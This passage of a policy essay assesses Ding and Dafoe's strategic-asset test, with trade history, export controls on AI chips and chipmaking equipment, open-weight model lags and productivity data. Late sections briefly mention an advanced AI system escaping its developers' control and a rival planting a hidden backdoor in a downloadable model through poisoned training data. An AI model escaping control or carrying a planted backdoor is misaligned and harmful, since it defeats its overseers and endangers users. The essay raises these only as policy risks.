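Trade in "high-tech" goods is one of their false positives. The United States had a high-tech trade deficit of $17 billion for 1985 to 1988 when counted by industry, but a surplus of $3.5 billion when counted by product. The industry figures included cash registers and weighing scales because the Commerce Department put them in the same category as computers. Alarm over such figures helped produce a collection of councils and commissions. This is a good example of bad measurement, but finding the error doesn't require a theory of externalities, and the surplus doesn't show which of the remaining products were strategic.

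Machine tools, the machines that cut and shape parts for other machines, are a better example. In 1986 the United States negotiated five-year limits on machine-tool exports from Japan and other countries, mainly out of concern for the defence industry. The limits covered the whole industry, including standard models that firms in many countries could make. They also held back emerging suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that would have made the United States less dependent on Japan. The danger lay in a few specialised tools, such as grinders for ceramics, where Japan dominated American imports. Asking who could cut off the supply of each tool would have led to a narrower and probably better policy.

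Rayon is the best example of a false negative. In November 1988 a clothing company called Avtex announced that it was closing because of foreign competition. It turned out to be the only producer of a rayon fibre used in American missiles and rockets. Other suppliers could have qualified, and other fibres might have worked, but the existing stock would have run out first. Officials and the aerospace industry hurriedly negotiated a deal to keep the company open.

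Rayon is an unglamorous product, more like potato chips than computer chips, and no list of advanced technologies would have included it. The Avtex case counts against both sides of the original dispute. Believers in the equal-value claim would have seen no reason to worry about Avtex, while anyone worried only about high technology would have overlooked it.

Ding and Dafoe also count military software as a false negative, but this example is less convincing. American weapons used about 400 programming languages and variants, and projects ran late and over budget. The Pentagon tried to impose a common language, Ada, but the office in charge never had more than $7 million a year, and the services fought the plan. The air force was responsible for one of the most complex software projects of the time, a new fighter, but sent nobody to a conference called to enforce common standards. Ada also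 cut the military off from commercial software, which was improving faster.

Ding and Dafoe argue that the Pentagon recognised the importance of software but neglected its value as infrastructure. Yet the Pentagon had put software on its list of twenty critical technologies and started a programme to standardise it across the services. It seems to have understood the problem fairly well but failed to make its branches cooperate. It is not obvious that a better definition of "strategic" would have persuaded the air force to attend the conference.

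Officials sometimes identified strategic assets correctly without the test. They protected supercomputers more actively than steel, although the steel market was far bigger. Experience with one generation of supercomputers helped with the next, and early sales let a firm build up software that its rivals lacked. By 1993 American firms had 85 percent of the European public-sector supercomputer market. The case for protecting memory chips was weaker because experience seldom carried over from one generation to the next.

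### How far to trust the test

The most serious practical problem is that the three factors have no agreed measures. Because the test multiplies the scores, errors in them compound. If reasonable judges can differ by 0.2 in either direction on each factor, an asset that one judge scores at 0.6 on all three could have an overall score anywhere from 0.064 to 0.512, an eightfold range. In the earlier example, a judge who gave the medical discovery 0.3 for nationalization instead of 0.1 would rate it exactly as strategic as the machine tool.

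People who accept the framework apply it differently. Wright (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, rated AI low on the cumulative logic, although Ding and Dafoe had found that all three logics applied to it. So the formula works better as a checklist than as a calculation. It can require officials who call an asset strategic to say who would neglect it and why rivals wouldn't share the benefit, which the Critical Technologies Panel did not have to do.

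Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that their list of logics is incomplete. They sketch a fourth, the "poisoned chalice", for parts that an adversary could tamper with before delivery, which can endanger a country even when it has plenty of them.

The history is weak evidence that using the test would make a country richer or stronger. Ding and Dafoe picked the rivalry with Japan partly because enough time had passed to judge which labels were wise, but an official in 1986 would not have had that hindsight. They also say that the history illustrates their theory but does not prove it. Even their machine-tool case is hard to judge, because Japan's later economic troubles weakened its toolmakers and removed the danger anyway.

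Ding and Dafoe go too far in claiming that wrongly identifying strategic assets hurt American competitiveness. Their article quotes the researchers Caroline Wagner and Steven Popper, who concluded that the lists had "little formal effect" on federal technology policy. Lists that officials mostly ignored can't have done much harm. The machine-tool limits did have real effects, but one bad trade agreement is weak evidence for a claim about the whole economy.

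The argument over definitions has continued since the article. The Carnegie Endowment's *US-China Technological Decoupling* (2022), published a year later, opens with much the same question. A report in the Republic of Agora (2026) sorts technologies by how widely they apply and how complex they are to produce. These scales roughly match the infrastructure and cumulative logics, but neither measures whether an enemy can cut off the supply, so they would be a poor guide to the strategic importance of nitrates or rayon.

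Ding has since put more weight on the infrastructure logic. According to the EIG podcast episode *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, about his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that being the first country to develop a new technology matters less than people think. The book's subtitle, *How Diffusion Shapes Economic Competition*, suggests he thinks it matters more how widely a country uses the technology.

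Ding and Dafoe warn against leaping from identifying a strategic asset to adopting an industrial policy for it, because governments overspend, attract lobbyists and crowd out private investment. The remedy also depends on which logic makes the asset strategic. Radar needed an authority that could make a navy and an air force share information, which money alone would not have achieved. For rayon, the Pentagon could have approved a second supplier, or stockpiled enough fibre to last until it found one.

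## Whether AI passes the test

Ding and Dafoe ended their 2021 article by applying the test to AI. They concluded that all three logics apply, that the infrastructure logic matters most, and that the dependency logic gets too much attention. They wrote before ChatGPT existed, and a good deal of evidence has emerged since.

Ding and Dafoe argue that the infrastructure logic applies to AI because it is a general-purpose technology, one that improves production across many industries. The usual examples are the steam engine, electricity and the computer. Companies that develop such a technology struggle to profit from all its uses, because the uses are varied and take a long time to pay off. Ding and Dafoe cite research on six earlier cases, which found that commercial development needed large, long-term government investment to speed it up. They expected AI to take decades to spread if it followed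 the same pattern. Electric power, for example, spread through manufacturing only with the help of the steam turbine, which arrived about a decade after the dynamo.

They thought the cumulative logic applied to some uses of AI more than others. Platforms such as Facebook and Amazon seemed to benefit from it, because more users supplied more data, which improved the models and attracted more users. A military lead would be hard to keep in uses that drew on open civilian research, such as recognising objects in reconnaissance images, but easier to keep in advanced weapons, where AI has to work with many other systems.

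On dependency, analysts were already preoccupied with whether the United States could deny China the chips that AI runs on. Ding and Dafoe suggested that this was partly because scholars of economic statecraft focus on trade and financial sanctions.

### The trouble with withholding chipmaking equipment

The paper's main example of conflicting logics is chipmaking equipment. American firms had about half the world market, and a national commission on AI wanted the government to keep using export controls to protect that position. Refusing to sell the equipment would exploit China's dependence on it.

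But the equipment industry is also strategic under the cumulative logic, which implies selling as much as possible worldwide. Suppose an export control forces an American toolmaker to give up its Chinese customers, and a Japanese firm takes them over. China still gets its machines, while the Japanese firm gets the revenue and the experience. The control has weakened an American industry and had little effect on China.

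How much this matters depends on whether foreign firms make an equivalent machine and whether their governments join in. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, Feith said that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and for pressure on allies not to "backfill" the lost sales, but that the government had not yet carried this out.

Even if allies cooperated fully, China's own toolmakers could still take over allied firms' customers. *Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that American controls have already led China to speed up its efforts to make its own chips. So controls on equipment may well delay a rival for some years, but they also give it a reason to develop its own.

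### Many users, modest productivity growth

AI found users in years rather than decades. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, less than four years after ChatGPT came out.

The productivity figures are much less dramatic. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1 percent over the previous year, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. Growth averaged 3.15 percent a year during the computer boom of 1996 to 2003, according to CSIS's *The Greenspan Lesson for the AI Race*. Over eight years, the lower rate would raise output per hour by about 18 percent and the higher rate by about 28 percent.

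On the EIG podcast in December 2024, Ding explained this kind of gap by describing how factories adopted electricity. Owners first replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts, which gained them little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own power supply and rearranged the factory around that. A company whose staff use ChatGPT to draft emails is probably still at the first stage, using the new technology without reorganizing its work around it.

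So Ding and Dafoe seem to have been wrong about how fast people would take up AI, but they may still be right that the economic gains would follow slowly. The productivity figure is a crude test of this, because nobody knows what growth would have been without AI, and many other things affect a single year's figure.

Ding predicted on the same podcast that AI would take "multiple decades" to significantly affect the economy. He granted that others could reasonably think AI is different because it can help to develop better AI, but replied that people would still have to deploy and monitor the systems and reorganise their work around them. His reply is fair for offices and factories, but weaker for uses where a better model is most of what the user needs, such as finding flaws in software.

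Ding argues more broadly that the balance of power between nations depends much more on how widely they use a general-purpose technology than on where it was invented. France produced many of the major breakthroughs of the First Industrial Revolution, but Britain had more people who understood applied mechanics. Between 1870 and 1913, the best American chemistry students went to Germany for their doctorates, yet the United States still pulled ahead because it trained more mechanical engineers.

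In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* (2024), Ding uses Japan as a cautionary example. He compares how efficiently Japanese and American industries turned labour and capital into output. Japan's efficiency gains kept pace with America's in the industries that produced information technology, but fell far behind in those that used it intensively. This bears directly on the old dispute about chips, because Japan's productivity growth stalled in the 1990s even though it had won much of the competition over memory chips.

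This is a problem for the people who were furious with Boskin. Ding rejects the equal-value claim, since he thinks a few technologies matter far more than the rest. But if the gains come from using computers, a country that makes potato chips, buys computer chips and uses them well could do better than one that makes computer chips but uses them poorly, as long as someone is willing to sell it the chips.

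Ding's theory rests on three industrial revolutions, a small sample, and historians studying them already know which country came out ahead. The theory also leaves open whether AI's benefits are rivalrous. The United States has about 340 million people, so at least seven in ten of OpenAI's weekly users must live in other countries. Most of what those users gain from ChatGPT does not go to the American economy.

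Investors do not seem to be neglecting AI development either. The world's largest AI data centre belongs to a private company, SpaceX. But investors might neglect worker training, because a firm that teaches its staff to work with AI can lose them to a competitor. Skilled workers also mostly stay in the country that trained them, so the benefits of training stay within a country more than AI models do. The infrastructure logic may therefore support funding technical colleges more than subsidising AI companies, which is close to what Ding recommends. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Ding for the ChinaTalk podcast, says that, in Ding's view, China is better at innovating than at spreading its inventions.

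### How long a lead lasts

The cumulative logic applies only if whoever is ahead can keep others out. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a useful test of whether this is true of AI, because their developers give away what a leading company would like to charge for.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each major open model became available a publicly available closed model had first matched its score. Several leading open models were roughly two to six months behind at launch. The best open model in December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

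Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag in hacking and cyber defence higher, at six to seven months. These lags are very short compared with the one in aircraft engines, where China's firms have trailed for decades.

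Prices also fall too fast for any company to keep profiting from an old model. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost per question of achieving 75 percent accuracy on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents to 0.04 cents. Most of that saving goes to users, which supports the infrastructure logic. But these figures measure the cost of running a model, not what a newcomer would have to spend to develop one as good as the leader's.

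Both measures may also understate the lead because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. Closed companies can also train on their users' reactions, an advantage that resembles learning by doing. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies this as the first clear technical area where closed laboratories could dominate open ones.

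A more serious problem is that AI may take over AI research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel instead expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics.

If that happens, a lag measured in months could become badly misleading. Suppose the leading laboratory is four months ahead when its AI doubles the speed of its research. In the four months its rival takes to reach the same point, the leader makes eight months' worth of progress at the old speed. If the leader's speed then doubles again, it makes sixteen months' worth over the next four months, while the rival makes eight. The rival is still four months behind, but the gap in their capabilities has grown from four months'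 worth of progress at the old speed to sixteen.

| Months since the first doubling | Leader's progress since then | Rival's progress, on the same scale | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 8 | 24 | 8 | 16 |

*(All progress in months' worth at the original speed.)*

The example assumes that the rival gets no help from the leader's work. In practice, the rival could copy published methods, or use the leader's models for its own research if they were on sale. So the lead would probably grow most if the leader kept its best models to itself. Research may also run into limits that cleverness doesn't remove, such as the number of chips available for experiments.

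The policy debate depends partly on this question. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* describes an argument that superintelligence, if achievable, would be hard to imitate quickly, so the United States should tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain. As the title suggests, the case for tighter controls is weaker if superintelligence isn't imminent. On the evidence so far, the cumulative logic is weak for AI models, but it could become the strongest of the three within a few years. A government can't wait for proof, because by then the lead would already exist.

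### Who can cut off whom

Dependency differs between models, chips and the machines that make chips, so "AI" is too broad a category for this part of the test.

AI models seem easy to cut off, because most customers reach them over the internet. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. A foreign company or ministry that relied on those models would have good reason to look for an alternative.

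It would find one, though. Nobody can withdraw a model that a user has already downloaded, and the best downloadable model is only a few months behind the leading ones. Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it, as Mozilla notes. So AI models are not much like nitrates in 1914, except for users who need the best models, such as those defending computer networks. Downloading a rival's model also carries the poisoned chalice risk, because the rival could have planted a hidden weakness in it. Ding and Dafoe cite research in which altering a single item of training data was enough to plant one in an AI system.

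Chips are much harder to replace. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) compares two of the largest AI data centres. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. The comparison covers only two sites, not the two countries as a whole, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss.

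The gap may not last. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models. This suggests that Chinese firms are finding a substitute for some of the Nvidia chips they need, much as Germany did with synthetic nitrogen. It doesn't prove that China can do without Nvidia, because serving users is generally less demanding than training a new model.

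In *CLM Insights*, Ding criticises controls on AI chips as an attempt to monopolise innovation, which he thinks no country can do with a general-purpose technology. Chinese models are only a short time behind the leading ones, which supports his view. But a country also needs chips to run AI for hundreds of millions of people. If spreading AI matters most, as Ding argues, a shortage of chips could hurt China by slowing that spread.

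American policy on chip exports has gone back and forth. The government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). *The Economics of Compute Export Controls* describes a January 2026 rule that capped total sales to China at half the volume of equivalent American sales, and a White House proposal for a 25 percent surcharge.

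An economist could defend the surcharge as a tax on the harm that a chip sale does to American security. The right rate would then depend on the size of the harm. CSIS treats the surcharge as a way to raise revenue, and cites it as one of several cases where the controls have served purposes other than national security.

Tech Policy Press' *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft* reports that Beijing has since indicated it will approve H200 purchases only in exceptional circumstances. Both governments seem to be applying the dependency logic to the same chip. American critics of the sales fear that they help China's military, and Beijing has reason to fear relying on a supplier that has already cut it off once.

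China also has leverage. It restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets between 2023 and 2025, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) describes. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* argues that this retaliation has turned export controls into a contest in which each side has something to withhold. Gallium is more like rayon than AI, in that few people would have named it as a technology of the future.

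A rough scoring of the three products would look like this:

| Product | Cumulative logic | Infrastructure logic | Dependency logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | Weak now, possibly very strong later | Strong, but much of the gain crosses borders | Weak, except for the newest models |
| AI chips | Fairly strong | Fairly strong, through the AI they run | Strong |
| Chipmaking equipment | Strong | Mostly indirect, through chips | Strong, but using it can cost sales |

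Ding and Dafoe were right that AI is important because it is broadly useful. Their complaint about the attention paid to dependency is fair for AI models, but less so for chips and chipmaking equipment, where the dependency logic currently has the best evidence behind it.

### Harms that every country shares

The test gives its oddest results for AI accidents. If an advanced system escaped its developers' control, the damage might spread across any border. The companies building such systems would bear only a small part of the damage, so they have too little reason to prevent it. This externality is large but not rivalrous.

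Ding and Dafoe score ozone this way, with a one for importance, a one for externality and a zero for nationalization. If research on preventing AI accidents scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, its strategic level is 0.081, well under half the 0.216 of the machine tool in the earlier example. The formula was not meant to rank everything a government does, so the lower score doesn't mean that this research deserves less of a president's time than the machine tool.

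Using the formula for AI still carries a danger, because it counts the advantage over rivals but leaves out the risk shared with them. A government that thinks of AI mainly as a strategic asset has a reason to hurry, and hurrying could make an accident more likely for everyone, including the country that is ahead. Preventing accidents also calls for different remedies, such as publishing safety research and agreeing on limits with the rivals that export controls are meant to hold back.

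Deliberate misuse is a more mixed case. A model that finds flaws in software can help one country break into another's networks, so a lead of six or seven months in that ability is rivalrous. But once an open model catches up, criminals everywhere can use it, and the harm is shared much more widely.

### The remark in the age of tariffs

The potato chip line has played only a small part in these disputes, mostly as a slogan for the other side. In an undated interview in International Policy Digest about tariffs and industrial policy, Ian Fletcher says that, "as the phrase goes", "it matters whether we make potato chips or computer chips", which reverses the meaning of the joke attributed to Boskin.

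The same interview criticises Trump's proposal for tariffs on everything as inefficient, because a tariff on T-shirts would raise prices without bringing much investment. A uniform tariff, like free trade, treats computer chips and potato chips alike. ITIF's *The Case for Policy Transformation* (2026) also faults Trump's trade policy for not separating the industries that matter to national power from the rest. ITIF would leave out furniture, cosmetics and toys, and accepts that children might not have many toys.

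Critics of industrial policy now often agree that some chips are special. *Does the CHIPS and Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy?*, from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, ranks semiconductors among the strongest national security cases for intervention, but warns that advocates exaggerate the importance of their own industries. A presentation by Rauh (2026) at the Hoover Institution, Boskin's home institution, sorts products by whether they are a real security concern. It counts defence-grade semiconductors as a concern but not patio chairs, and calls chip factories of the kind the CHIPS Act subsidises a "genuine tradeoff".

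The remaining disagreement is largely about where to draw the line. ITIF counts cars as an industry that supports national power, because carmakers share suppliers and skills with defence firms, while Rauh puts passenger vehicles in the same group as the patio chairs. Ding and Dafoe's test would probably lead to Rauh's conclusion about finished cars, since many friendly countries make them. The question would then be whether particular parts are strategic.

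Agreeing that chips are special doesn't settle what to do about them either. The Trump administration has imposed tariffs on semiconductor imports on national security grounds. ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) argues that such tariffs would raise the price of information technology, so Americans would buy less of it and the economy would grow more slowly. The 1986 agreement with Japan also raised prices for buyers, and this flaw matters more if Ding is right that the countries that use the technology most gain the most.
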